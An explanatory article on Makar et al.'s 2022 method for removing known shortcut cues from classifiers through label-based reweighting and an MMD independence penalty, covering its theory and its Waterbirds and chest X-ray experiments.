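# Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels (Makar et al., 2022)

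## Shortcuts as a causal problem

*Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (Makar et al., 2022) presents a method for training a classifier to ignore a known misleading cue, such as the background of a photograph, when the cue is labeled in the training data but not in later data. The method weights the training examples so that the cue and the correct answer are no longer correlated. It also adds a penalty that pushes the model's internal features toward having the same distribution whether the cue is present or absent.

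A classifier here is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns the probability that it belongs to one of two classes. Training fits this function to labelled examples from a training distribution, a process that produces certain kinds of picture with certain frequencies. In use, the classifier receives examples from a test distribution, which may differ from the training distribution. A loss measures how bad a single prediction is. Makar and colleagues use the logistic loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, so giving that class a probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 99% gives a loss of 0.01. The average loss over a whole distribution is the expected loss, or risk. Standard training lowers the average loss on the training examples, using any features that help.

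Suppose the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Half the birds are waterbirds, and 90% of each type appear against the matching background. A classifier that uses only the background is then right 90% of the time. If the correlation is removed, so that each type appears equally often on water and on land, its accuracy falls to 50%. If the correlation is reversed, its accuracy falls to 10%, although neither the classifier nor the birds have changed.

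Real networks have a milder form of this problem. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a dataset made by placing birds from one photo collection on backgrounds from another. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A network trained in the standard way reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

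*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. The usual test on a random held-out part of the data therefore does not reveal the shortcut, because the shortcut works there too. Larger datasets have not eliminated the problem. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) still attributes failures of visual question-answering models to objects that keep appearing with the same backgrounds.

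### The causal graph and its assumptions

In the training data, the bird and the background both predict the label, and nothing in the data shows that one of these links is temporary. Makar and colleagues supply this knowledge with a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect.

In the paper's causal graph, X is the image, Y is the main label (1 for a waterbird) and V is the auxiliary label (1 for a water background). Both labels have arrows into X, since the kind of bird and the kind of place determine what the camera records. Y affects X only through the stable features X*, such as the bill, plumage and feet. A dashed line, rather than a causal arrow, connects Y and V because an unobserved third factor makes them correlate. For example, a photographer who works on the coast will photograph more waterbirds and more water backgrounds. *Counterfactual Invariance to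 Spurious Correlations* (Veitch et al., 2021), a related paper with one author in common, adds selection as a second source of correlation. If a film dataset keeps only titles with at least 100 reviews, and horror films get that many only if they are excellent, then genre and rating will correlate in the dataset even if they do not elsewhere.

In the graph, the label causes the input, which excludes many problems. *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction* (Makar and D'Amour, 2022), a follow-up that uses the same graph, gives the example of predicting cardiovascular disease from environmental risk factors, where the input causes the label. The graph also has no causal link between Y and V. A chest drain in the X-ray of a collapsed lung would violate this assumption, since doctors insert the drain because of the collapse.

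The stable features must also be recoverable: some unknown function must return X* exactly from X. Mist that hides a bird's bill would violate this assumption. A less obvious failure occurs when the label and shortcut interact. Makar and D'Amour point out that heart conditions look very different in children's and adults' electrocardiograms, so if age is the shortcut, there may be no set of features that carries the diagnosis without also depending on age. They think the assumption is safer for pneumonia in chest X-rays with sex as the shortcut, because the two interact little in the image.

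Every combination of Y and V that can occur at test time must also occur in training. The training data barely meets this condition, with 56 pictures of waterbirds on land. Without them, it would contain no evidence about how a classifier treats such pictures, and reweighting could not create any.

Lastly, somebody must know what the shortcut is and label it with two values. This is probably the assumption that fails most often. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that did well on scans from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and to use that hospital's pneumonia rate in its predictions. A developer who had never thought of the token would have had no V to label. Finding such cues is a research problem of its own. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers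 by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) presents a pipeline that identifies the sounds behind a classifier's decisions, and it revealed reliance on laughter to detect applause. Makar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest similar exploratory tools, adding that choosing what to exclude takes judgement about the problem. The restriction to two values is less serious. Real backgrounds include forests and car parks as well as lakes, and they sketch extensions to several categories, though they analyse only two.

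### Risk invariance

Under the graph, the joint distribution of everything in the problem splits into four factors:

P(Y) · P(V | Y) · P(X* | Y) · P(X | X*, V)

This factorization can be read as a process that samples a bird type, samples a background given the type, samples the bird's features given the type, and composes the image from the features and background. The test distributions that Makar and colleagues consider keep three of these factors as they are in training and change only P(V | Y), the frequency of each background within each class. That frequency can change by any amount, as long as no combination of bird type and background appears that was absent from training.

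This guarantee is precise but fairly narrow. It doesn't cover a new camera that renders plumage differently, or a clinic where pneumonia is twice as common, since P(Y) is different there. Makar and D'Amour note that a reweighted version of the risk could accommodate changes in P(Y), but it would require more notation.

A predictor is risk-invariant if its risk is the same under every distribution in the family. To see what this demands, write R(v, y) for the average loss on examples with V = v and Y = y. These four numbers do not vary across the family, because the pictures within each combination stay the same. Only the mixture varies. With q₀ and q₁ for the share of water backgrounds among landbirds and among waterbirds, the risk is

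P(Y=0) · [R(0,0) + q₀ · (R(1,0) − R(0,0))] + P(Y=1) · [R(0,1) + q₁ · (R(1,1) − R(0,1))]

Because the shares q₀ and q₁ can vary independently, the risk stays constant exactly when both differences in round brackets are zero, provided both classes occur. Risk invariance therefore holds if and only if, within each class, the average loss is the same for V = 0 and V = 1. The background-only classifier does not meet this condition. If it assigns 90% probability to the class that matches the background, its loss is 0.11 on matching pictures and 2.30 on the others. Its risk then rises from 0.33 in training to 1.20 without the correlation and 2.08 with the correlation reversed.

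A classifier can have equal average losses and still use V. Suppose half of all waterbirds face left and half face right, whatever the background. On water, a classifier gives the correct class a probability of 90% for birds facing left and 60% for birds facing right, and on land it does the opposite. If it treats landbirds the same way, its average loss within each class is identical on both backgrounds, so it is risk-invariant. Yet moving any single bird from water to land changes the prediction. Veitch and colleagues use a stricter requirement, counterfactual invariance, which says that the prediction for an individual input must not change when the shortcut alone changes. Makar and D'Amour describe risk invariance as the weaker property and see this as an advantage, because nobody has to say what an X-ray would have looked like if the patient had been of the other sex, which is a contested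 idea. But risk invariance may not be enough for a user who wants the same prediction for the same bird on any background.

Invariance also does not guarantee good predictions. A classifier that predicts 50% for every input has a risk of 0.69 under every distribution in the family. The goal is therefore the risk-invariant predictor with the lowest risk.

### The unconfounded distribution

The family includes an unconfounded distribution P°, in which waterbirds and water backgrounds have the same overall frequencies as in the training data but are independent, so P°(V | Y) = P(V). Its graph has no dashed line. By Proposition 1, the best possible predictor under P° uses only X* and is also the best risk-invariant predictor for the whole family.

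The first part follows from Bayes' rule. For an image x with stable features x*, the probability of each class is proportional to

P(Y) · P(x* | Y) · [P(x | x*, V=0) · P(V=0 | Y) + P(x | x*, V=1) · P(V=1 | Y)]

The square bracket measures how well the rest of the picture fits each class once the stable features are known. Under P°, P(V | Y) becomes P(V), so the bracket has the same value for waterbirds and landbirds and cancels. The remaining expression depends on the image only through x*. Because x* can be recovered from the image, a classifier given only pixels can in principle compute this expression.

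Any predictor that uses only X* has the same risk on every member of the family. Its risk depends on the joint distribution of X* and Y, which is determined by P(X* | Y) and P(Y), and all members share both.

The last step is to show that no other risk-invariant predictor does better. Suppose one had lower risk than the predictor built on X* under some distribution in the family. Because its risk is invariant, it would have that same lower risk under P°. This is a contradiction, because the predictor built on X* has the lowest risk of any predictor under P°.

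The same reasoning gives the stronger result that no predictor, invariant or not, has a lower worst-case risk over the family than the stable one. Under P°, every predictor's risk is at least as high as the stable predictor's, which is constant across the family. Someone who knows only that the test distribution lies in the family, and wants to limit the worst case, can therefore do no better than to use X* alone. Veitch and colleagues prove a corresponding result for counterfactually invariant predictors when the shortcut carries no real information about the label.

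Proposition 1 concerns an ideal predictor with full knowledge of the distribution. It does not show how to recover X* from a finite set of photographs, so the paper uses weights and a penalty to approximate that recovery.

### What ignoring the shortcut costs

Proposition 1 shows that the stable predictor is optimal under P°, but the training data do not come from P°. The proposition therefore does not establish that a robust predictor could match the best performance on the training distribution. Makar and colleagues present their setting as one where this is possible in principle and only shortcut learning prevents it.

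The bracket in Bayes' rule shows what is different in training. There P(V | Y) really does depend on Y, so the bracket no longer cancels. If the background can be read off the image, only the term for the observed background v survives, and the best predictor for the training distribution satisfies

log-odds = stable log-odds + log [P(v | Y=1) / P(v | Y=0)]

where the log-odds of a probability p is log [p / (1 − p)] and the stable log-odds is what X* alone supports. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, state the same formula for text. In the bird example the extra term is log 9, or about 2.2, on water and −2.2 on land. How much difference it makes depends on how much the bird itself gives away:

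| Probability of waterbird from stable features | Training-optimal probability on water | Training-optimal probability on land |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 10% |
| 70% | 95% | 21% |
| 90% | 99% | 50% |
| 99% | 99.9% | 92% |

When a bird is so blurred that it could equally be either type, the prediction depends entirely on the background. Using the background is the right choice in training, where it cuts the expected loss on such a picture from 0.69 to 0.33. When the bird alone gives a 99% probability of the correct type, the predicted probability stays above 91% even on the wrong background, and using the background cuts the expected loss only from 0.056 to 0.039. A background cue of this strength changes the predicted type, and so affects accuracy, only when the probability based on the bird alone is between 10% and 90%.

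So ignoring the shortcut preserves accuracy on the training distribution only where the stable features nearly determine the label. Makar and D'Amour note in their follow-up that, in general, a model whose predictions are independent of V within each class must have less than optimal accuracy on that distribution. In experiments with product reviews, Veitch and colleagues found that the models that held up best under shift did somewhat worse on data like the training data.

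The paper's claim holds up better for tasks such as classifying clear photographs of birds. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020), which Makar et al. cite at this point, distinguishes tasks where the stable features are only partly informative from tasks where they completely determine the label. Using the shortcut can improve training accuracy only in the first kind of task, but models trained in the standard way often use it in the second kind too.

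*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang et al., 2023) shows this in a simple case, with a linear classifier trained on 1,000 examples with 300 input features. One feature equalled the label, another was a shortcut that agreed with the label 90% of the time, and the rest were noise. The shortcut was on a scale ten times larger, so a small weight on it had a large effect. The classifier fitted the training data perfectly but scored below 40% on test data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. It had used the shortcut for most training examples and memorised noise to get the exceptions right. A stable predictor that used only the feature equal to the label would also have fitted the training data perfectly, so the failure was due entirely to which of several perfect fits the training procedure produced.

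## Reweighting, the independence penalty and what is proved

The best risk-invariant predictor is the best predictor under the unconfounded distribution P°, but the training photographs come from a distribution in which bird and background are correlated. Makar and colleagues correct for this by giving each training example a weight that depends only on its two labels:

u(y, v) = P(y) · P(v) / P(y, v)

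The numerator is how often a pair of labels would occur if the two labels were independent, and the denominator is how often the pair occurs in training. In the bird example, bird and background match in 90% of pictures, so each matching pair makes up 45% of the data and each mismatched pair 5%. If bird and background were independent, each of the four pairs would make up 25%. A matching picture therefore gets a weight of 0.25/0.45 ≈ 0.56, and a mismatched one gets 0.25/0.05 = 5.

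Weighted averages then come out as they would under P°. The average loss within a combination, R(v, y), is the same under both distributions, so

Σ P(y, v) · u(y, v) · R(v, y) = Σ P(y) · P(v) · R(v, y)

and the right-hand side is the risk under P°. With unlimited data, minimising the weighted loss would therefore be enough to remove the shortcut.

With limited data, the weighted loss is noisy. Of 1,000 training pictures, the 100 mismatched ones carry half the total weight, so the result depends heavily on which 100 were sampled. *Effective Sample Size for Importance Sampling based on discrepancy measures* (Martino, Elvira and Louzada, 2016) examines a common approximation that measures this loss of precision as an effective sample size. The approximation is one divided by the sum of the squared weights, after the weights are scaled to sum to one. Here the effective sample is 360 pictures,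 or 36% of the data. With balanced classes and a share p of matching pictures, the effective share is 4p(1 − p), so at p = 99% the effective sample is only about 4% of the data.

Reweighting also does little to favour one classifier over another when both fit every training picture. A flexible network can bring the loss close to zero under any weights, either by recognising birds or by using the background and memorising the exceptions, as the linear classifier of Puli and colleagues did. Another criterion is therefore needed to choose between these solutions.

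### The independence penalty

Makar and colleagues add a penalty on the representation, the list of numbers φ(x) that the network computes from an image x. A final classifier h turns this list into a probability. Under P°, the stable features are independent of the background, so a representation that contained only those features would have the same distribution on water and on land.

The penalty measures the distance from this ideal with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For two distributions P and Q and a class of functions Ω, it is

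MMD(P, Q) = sup over ω in Ω of ( E_P[ω(Z)] − E_Q[ω(Z)] )

In words, one looks for the function in Ω whose average differs most between the two groups, and the MMD is that difference. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, explain that Ω must be rich enough for the MMD to be zero only when the distributions are equal, yet restricted enough for estimates from finite samples to converge quickly. They take the functions of norm at most one in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, a space of functions built from a similarity measure k called a kernel. The squared MMD then has a formula that needs no search:

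MMD² = E[k(z, z′)] + E[k(w, w′)] − 2 · E[k(z, w)]

Here z and z′ are independent draws from P, and w and w′ are independent draws from Q. Makar and colleagues use the radial basis function kernel, which equals 1 when two representations are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If all water pictures shared one representation and all land pictures shared another far away, the squared MMD would be about 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. It would be 0 if the two groups had the same distribution.

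The full training objective is

Σᵢ uᵢ · ℓ(h(φ(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + α · MMD²(φ given V = 0, φ given V = 1)

where ℓ is the logistic loss and α sets the strength of the penalty. The weights enter the MMD too, since each pair of pictures counts in proportion to the product of their weights. The auxiliary label appears only in the weights and the penalty, so the finished classifier needs nothing but the image.

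The user must still choose α and the kernel's bandwidth, which sets how close two representations must be to count as similar. Makar and colleagues try α = 1,000, 100,000 and 10 million, and bandwidths of 10, 100 and 1,000. They do not select the combination on held-out prediction alone, because a network can overfit the penalty as well as the labels, making the MMD small on the training images but larger on new ones.

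Makar et al. use two-step cross-validation to select a model, which requires no data from the test distribution. For each model, they first compute the weighted MMD on each of five parts of the validation data. They then use a t-test to check whether the mean of the five values differs from zero, and discard the model if the p-value is below 0.05. From the remaining models they choose the best performer, which Makar and D'Amour describe as the one with the lowest logistic loss.

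The t-test is a rough filter. It can discard a good model because, as Gretton and colleagues point out, this type of MMD estimate is biased upward, so its average is above zero even when the two distributions are equal. It can also miss a real difference, because with only five values a noisy difference may not reach significance.

### Why the penalty needs the weights

On the correlated training data, a perfect bird detector predicts "waterbird" for 90% of images with water backgrounds and 10% of those with land backgrounds, because those are the actual proportions of waterbirds. An unweighted penalty counts this difference against the detector, even though the detector ignores the background.

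A classifier avoids the penalty only if it predicts "waterbird" equally often on both backgrounds, which limits its accuracy on the training distribution to at most 60%. It could reach 60% by mislabelling 40 of every 90 waterbirds on water and 40 of every 90 landbirds on land. Because those errors depend on the background, such a classifier uses the shortcut in reverse.

The weights remove the conflict by balancing the two bird types on each background. Among 100 pictures with water backgrounds, each of the 90 waterbirds gets a weight of 0.56 and each of the 10 landbirds gets a weight of 5, so both types total 50. The weights balance the land pictures in the same way, so the perfect detector labels 50% of each weighted group "waterbird".

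In Proposition A6, Makar and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers whose coefficient vector has length at most A. On correlated data, the tightest limit on the unweighted MMD that still admits the best risk-invariant predictor is c · A, where c > 0. Any tighter limit excludes that predictor, so enforcing more invariance introduces bias. The constant c arises because the average water picture and the average land picture differ in their birds as well as their backgrounds.

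Fairness research has a similar problem, with a protected attribute such as sex in place of the background. Demographic parity requires predictions to be independent of the attribute. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) objects that if loan defaults correlate with group membership, demographic parity forbids even a perfect predictor of default. It proposes equalized odds, which requires independence only among people with the same true outcome, so a perfect predictor always satisfies it.

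Makar and colleagues equate the unweighted penalty with demographic parity. Their weighted penalty encourages the same independence, but under P°, where the label and the attribute are unrelated, so independence does not conflict with accuracy. Makar and D'Amour prove that if the label affects the predictions at all, the best risk-invariant predictor violates demographic parity on every distribution in the family except P°.

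An unweighted penalty is still the right choice for some problems. Veitch and colleagues give the example of predicting how many readers will find a product review helpful, with the review's sentiment as the shortcut. The text causes the label in this example. If sentiment and helpfulness correlate only through a common cause, such as the type of product, any predictor whose output would stay the same if the sentiment changed must satisfy the unweighted condition.

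The wrong penalty can do harm. Veitch and colleagues also trained models to tell from a review whether a product carried the tag "Clothing", a task in which the label causes the text. When they swapped positive and negative adjectives, models trained with the unweighted penalty changed their predictions more than models trained with no penalty.

### Comparing within each class

For graphs like that of the bird problem, Veitch and colleagues compare the two backgrounds separately within each class:

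MMD(f given V=0, Y=0; f given V=1, Y=0) + MMD(f given V=0, Y=1; f given V=1, Y=1)

where f is the model's prediction. This matches equalized odds. A perfect detector answers "waterbird" for every waterbird on either background and for no landbird, so both terms are zero without any weights.

The within-class condition is also stronger. If predictions have the same distribution on both backgrounds within each class, so do the losses, and Makar and D'Amour use this to prove risk invariance. Independence under P° is not enough by itself. For example, a classifier might correctly classify 90% of birds of each type on land and 70% on water, perhaps because spray blurs the pictures. With balanced classes, it predicts "waterbird" half the time on both backgrounds, so a penalty on its predictions would be zero. But its accuracy falls towards 70% as water backgrounds become more common.

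Makar and colleagues prefer the weighted penalty because deep networks train on small batches of pictures, and the within-class penalty is hard to estimate from each batch alone. In a batch of 16 where 10% of the examples are positive, the within-class comparison for positives uses about two examples. The bird data has more waterbirds, but only one picture in 20 shows a waterbird on land, so 44% of random batches of 16 contain none, and waterbirds on land and water can't be compared. In the paper's bird experiments, the within-class version was far less accurate than the weighted one at this batch size, and its results varied more at every batch size tested.

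A shortage of rare pictures also affects the weighted penalty. If a batch has no landbirds on water, no weights can balance its water group, and the penalty again counts against a correct classifier. Makar and D'Amour warn that very skewed data make the weights and the penalty volatile. They suggest comparing the penalty's value on training and validation data, for both the weighted and within-class versions. A large gap for one version favours using the other.

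### How far the risk can rise under shift

The theory concerns the difference between the risk on a test distribution, R_t, and the weighted average loss on the training sample, R̂. Makar and colleagues split it at the risk under P°, written R°:

R_t − R̂ = (R_t − R°) + (R° − R̂)

The structural gap, R_t − R°, is the change in risk when the link between bird and background changes. The learning gap, R° − R̂, exists because the training sample is finite and has to be reweighted.

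Proposition 2 bounds the structural gap. If the MMD between the representations for V = 0 and V = 1 under P° is at most τ, the risk on any test distribution in the family exceeds the risk under P° by at most 2τ. The bound requires the label to be an exact function of the representation, and Ω to contain the loss and its product with the label.

The proof uses the losses R(v, y) again. D₀ denotes P(Y=0) · [R(0,0) − R(1,0)], and D₁ denotes P(Y=1) · [R(0,1) − R(1,1)]. Each is the difference in average loss between land and water within one class, multiplied by the probability of that class.

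1. The loss depends on the label as well as the representation. If the label is a function of the representation, then so is the loss, and the MMD limits how much its average can differ between backgrounds. Hence D₀ + D₁ is at most τ in absolute value.
2. Reversing the sign of the loss for landbirds gives another function of the representation. The same limit applies, so D₁ − D₀ is also at most τ in absolute value.
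3. Adding or subtracting these two quantities and halving the result shows that neither D₀ nor D₁ can exceed τ in absolute value.
4. The structural gap is β₀D₀ + β₁D₁, where each β is the change in the share of land backgrounds within a class and lies between −1 and 1. The gap is therefore at most 2τ.

The classifier that does worse on water shows why the label must be a function of the representation. If its representation consists only of its answer, the MMD is zero, but the answer does not determine the label and the risk varies. Clear photographs of birds may come close to meeting the condition, while blurred photographs and uncertain diagnoses do not. Strictly speaking, the paper's bird experiment also violates it, because Makar and colleagues flip 1% of the labels at random, and no function of an image can reproduce random flips.

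The bound also depends on the scale of Ω. The kernel formula covers functions of norm at most one, so if the loss had norm 10, the bound would be 20τ instead of 2τ. The paper assumes that Ω contains the loss but does not estimate the loss's norm, so a measured MMD of 0.01 does not guarantee that the risk will rise by at most 0.02.

### Learning from fewer examples

Makar and colleagues analyse the learning gap for linear models, in which the representation is the single number w · x and the sigmoid function h turns it into a probability. They compare the set of models constrained only by L2 regularisation, a standard limit on the length of the weight vector (‖w‖ ≤ A), with the set that must also satisfy MMD ≤ τ.

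Proposition 3 states that, under P°, if the set of models without the extra limit contains the best risk-invariant predictor, the set with the limit contains it too. This is true even at τ = 0, because that predictor's output is independent of the background. The limit therefore discards only worse models. It does so even when the training data have no correlation to correct, so the theory predicts a benefit in that case too.

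Proposition 4 shows that the limit restricts the part of w that points along Δ, the difference between the average input with V = 0 and the average input with V = 1 under P°. This part can have length at most τ/‖Δ‖, since a longer part would make the average of w · x differ by more than τ between backgrounds. The paper's notation is easy to misread because it marks the part along Δ, the shortcut direction, with the subscript ⊥ and the part at right angles to Δ with ∥.

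Proposition 5 turns this into a statement about Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the best model in a set can match random labels of +1 and −1 on n examples. A set that matches random labels well can also fit accidents of the training sample, so lower complexity gives a tighter bound on the learning gap. If the two parts of any input have lengths of at most B⊥ and B∥, the complexity is at most

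- A · √(B∥² + B⊥²) / √n with the L2 limit alone
- (A · B∥ + τ · B⊥/‖Δ‖) / √n with both limits

Suppose A = 1, B∥ = 1, B⊥ = 3 and ‖Δ‖ = 4, so that the background dominates the picture. The L2 bound is √10/√n, or about 3.16/√n. With the MMD limit, the bound is (1 + 0.75τ)/√n, which is lower than the L2 bound when τ is below about 2.88. At τ = 0 it falls to 1/√n, so reaching the same value takes only a tenth as many examples as with L2.

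The penalty cannot raise the true complexity, because adding a limit can only remove models from a set. It appears to do harm above 2.88 only because the proof bounds the two directions separately. The size of the benefit is less certain, because the proposition compares two upper bounds and either could be loose. The benefit also depends on the shortcut being prominent. With B⊥ = 0.5 in place of 3, the bound falls only from 1.12/√n to 1/√n.

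These figures assume training data from P°. For correlated data, Proposition A8 gives a bound that also grows with the largest weight and the average squared weight, which are 5 and 2.78 in the bird example. The average squared weight is one divided by the effective fraction of the sample (0.36 here), so the bound loosens as the effective sample size falls. The penalty can partly offset this by shrinking the set of models.

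Proposition A8 treats the weights as known, although in practice they are estimated by counting label pairs. Makar and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, under mild assumptions, errors in the weights have only a small, higher-order effect on the final classifier. This is reassuring for large datasets, but the original Waterbirds data has only 56 waterbirds on land. A count of 56 has a random error of about 13%, which gives the largest weight about the same error.

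The complexity bounds do not apply to the deep networks in the experiments, because a deep network learns its representation during training and so no fixed direction Δ separates the backgrounds throughout. Makar and colleagues say that extensions to neural networks are possible but do not derive one. The proofs also assume a hard limit on the MMD under P°, whereas training adds a penalty estimated from small batches and may not find the minimum of the objective.

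## The bird and chest X-ray experiments

The complexity bounds apply only to linear models, so the case for using the method on deep networks depends on experiments. Makar and colleagues ran two. One uses composite bird photographs, where they chose both the bird and the background. The other uses real chest X-rays, where they controlled only how often each kind of patient appeared.

### Waterbirds

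For the first experiment, the team made a new version of Waterbirds by pasting gulls and warblers onto pictures of water and land, then flipped 1% of the labels at random. The classifier was a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image network, already trained on other photographs. The team trained each network for 200 epochs, or passes through the training data, and ran 20 simulations.

Makar et al. used two training sets. In one, bird and background were uncorrelated, and in the other they matched in 90% of pictures. They then tested the networks on data with correlations ranging from strongly reversed to strongly matching.

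Testing at several correlations between bird type and background shows whether a classifier relies on the background, which a test at one correlation cannot do. As the share of birds on matching backgrounds falls, the expected loss rises steadily for a classifier that relies on the background but stays the same for one that ignores it.

The experiments compared the method with standard training and with altered versions of the method, which help to show which part is responsible for its results. One version used only the weights. Another used only the penalty, which without the weights conflicts with accuracy when bird and background are correlated. A third used the within-class penalty.

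With the correlated training set, the full method improved results most on test sets where the correlation was very different from that in training, so that kinds of pictures that were rare in training became common. Most of the improvement came from the weighted penalty, and weights alone achieved much less. This is expected for a network that can fit every training picture.

The full method also did better than standard training when the training set had no correlation to remove. The theory predicts this for linear models, and a deep network could plausibly benefit for the same reason. For instance, to fit a picture of a gull with a flipped label, the network has to memorise something about that picture, which could be the harbour behind the bird.

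This second result, however, depends on clean data. Makar and colleagues had removed unsuitable backgrounds by hand. When they repeated the experiment with the original, noisier backgrounds, no method clearly performed best in the uncorrelated setting.

Noise in the auxiliary label weakens both the penalty and the weights. Suppose 10% of background labels are wrong, at random, and the two backgrounds are equally common. Each group the penalty compares then contains some pictures of the other kind, which shrinks the measured MMD by 20% when bird and background are uncorrelated. The noise does more harm to the weights when bird and background are correlated. If 90% of backgrounds truly match the bird, the noisy labels show a match in only 82% of pictures. Weights based on the noisy labels leave 74% of the weighted data truly matching, instead of the intended 50%. Few practitioners will check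 thousands of backgrounds by hand, so the bird results probably overstate somewhat how well the method would work in practice.

The within-class penalty did poorly on the bird pictures because it is hard to estimate from small batches. With larger batches or more balanced data, it might do as well as the weighted penalty or better.

### Chest X-rays

The medical experiment adapts an earlier one. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, trained networks to recognise patients' attributes from their X-rays. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 X-rays from 65,240 patients, a network recognised the patient's sex with an AUROC of 1.00, a task clinicians find difficult. Heat maps of the image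 regions that most influenced the network highlighted breast tissue and the shoulder blades.

Sex is therefore an easy shortcut for a network to learn. Jabbour and colleagues trained a network on data in which sex correlated perfectly with pneumonia, then tested it on patients for whom the two were uncorrelated. Its AUROC for pneumonia was 0.63, compared with 0.82 for a network trained on uncorrelated data.

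Makar and colleagues used a less extreme correlation. Their task was to separate CheXpert patients with pneumonia from patients with no finding at all. Leaving out other lung conditions makes this easier than diagnosis in a hospital, since, as Makar and D'Amour note, some of those conditions look much like pneumonia. The team removed most of the healthy women from the training data, so that 30% of all patients had pneumonia but 90% of the women and 10% of the men did. These frequencies imply that women made up a quarter of the training data, and they determine the weights:

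| Patients | Share of training data | Share if sex and pneumonia were independent | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy women | 2.5% | 17.5% | 7 |
| Men with pneumonia | 7.5% | 22.5% | 3 |
| Healthy men | 67.5% | 52.5% | 0.78 |
| Women with pneumonia | 22.5% | 7.5% | 0.33 |

The effective sample size is about 43% of the data. The scarcity of healthy women is a harder problem, since about 20% of random 64-image batches include no healthy women.

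The network was a DenseNet-121, another common image network, trained for 10 epochs in each of five simulations. The main AUROC results were:

| Training method | Same correlation as in training | Shifted correlation | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and weighted penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Weights only | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| Standard training | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.09 |

The most informative comparison is between the first two rows, which differ only in the penalty. Adding the penalty lowered performance by 0.01 without a shift and raised it by 0.06 with one. The gain is about three standard errors. By a conventional t-test with five runs of each method, a gap that large would occur about 2% of the time if the penalty made no difference, so the gain is probably real, though its size is uncertain. Under shift, this penalty beat the within-class penalty by less than two standard errors,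 which is too little to settle which is better on these images.

The full method did not make the classifier invariant. AUROC depends only on how the scores are distributed among positive examples and among negative ones, so a classifier that used only the stable features would have the same AUROC on both test sets, apart from sampling noise. The 0.10 drop suggests that the network still used sex, or something in the image correlated with it. Makar and colleagues caution that some dependence on the shortcut remains.

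The shifted test set has a different share of pneumonia cases from the training data, although the formal family of test distributions holds that share fixed. This difference would matter for a comparison of average losses, but it does not affect AUROC, which stays the same if pneumonia becomes more or less common while the images within each class keep the same distribution.

### The weak baseline

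In the bottom row of the results, where the training correlation still held, standard training scored 0.71, far below the reweighted network's 0.86. This is odd because standard training could use sex as a shortcut, so it should have done well there.

The size of the shortfall becomes clear from a classifier that looks at nothing but sex. In the training distribution, 75% of pneumonia patients are women, compared with 3.6% of healthy patients. Predicting pneumonia for every woman and health for every man therefore gives an AUROC of

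(0.75 + 0.964) / 2 ≈ 0.86

Since a network can predict sex from these images almost perfectly, standard training should have reached at least about 0.86 by using the shortcut alone. It reached only 0.71, so it had apparently learned neither the shortcut nor the disease well. Its drop under shift was also the smallest in the table. This looks more like an unstable or undertrained baseline than a network that relied heavily on sex and failed when the correlation changed. The full method's lead of 0.13 over it under shift is therefore weak evidence about shortcut removal.

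Makar and D'Amour's follow-up supports this reading. They returned to the same X-ray task with the published code, using 21,232 studies and training for 50 epochs instead of 10. They tested on six distributions with the same share of pneumonia cases. This time standard training gave the best AUROC on the training distribution, but it deteriorated quickly as the correlation weakened and reversed. The weighted penalty did worse than standard training near the training correlation and better far from it. The network with the unweighted penalty used sex in reverse, as the arithmetic of the bird example predicts.

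Longer training may not be the whole explanation, because the correlation was also different. In the follow-up, 90% of pneumonia patients were women and 90% of healthy patients were men. Men with pneumonia therefore get the largest weight, 6.6, while healthy women get 3.4.

The follow-up gives stronger evidence that the weighted penalty reduces reliance on sex, but it did not include a network trained with weights alone. The evidence that the penalty adds something to the weights on X-rays therefore still comes only from the five simulations of the original experiment. The follow-up's error bars come from resampling the test set 1,000 times, so they reflect variation in which patients were in that set but not variation between training runs. Makar and D'Amour trained 30 models in total, which is just enough to run each combination of settings once.

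### Missing comparisons and constructed correlations

The original experiments do not include group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, which is a standard method for this problem. Sagawa and colleagues tested it in the paper that introduced Waterbirds. It needs the same information as the weighted penalty, namely the main and auxiliary labels of every training example. Where standard training minimises the average loss, group DRO minimises the largest of the average losses for the four combinations of bird and background:

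max over v and y of R(v, y)

In practice, training gives more weight to whichever combination currently has the highest loss. The target is also broader than Makar and colleagues' target because it covers any mixture of the four combinations, including mixtures with more or fewer waterbirds.

Like reweighting, group DRO has little left to improve once a network fits every training picture. Sagawa and colleagues found that regularisation made a large difference:

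| Training on the original Waterbirds | Worst-group accuracy, standard training | Worst-group accuracy, group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regularisation | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong L2 penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |

A strong L2 penalty or early stopping keeps the network from fitting all the training data. Standard training then gives up accuracy on the rare combinations to do well on the common ones, while group DRO prevents this. Group DRO's average accuracy remained high, at 96.6% with the L2 penalty and 93.2% with early stopping.

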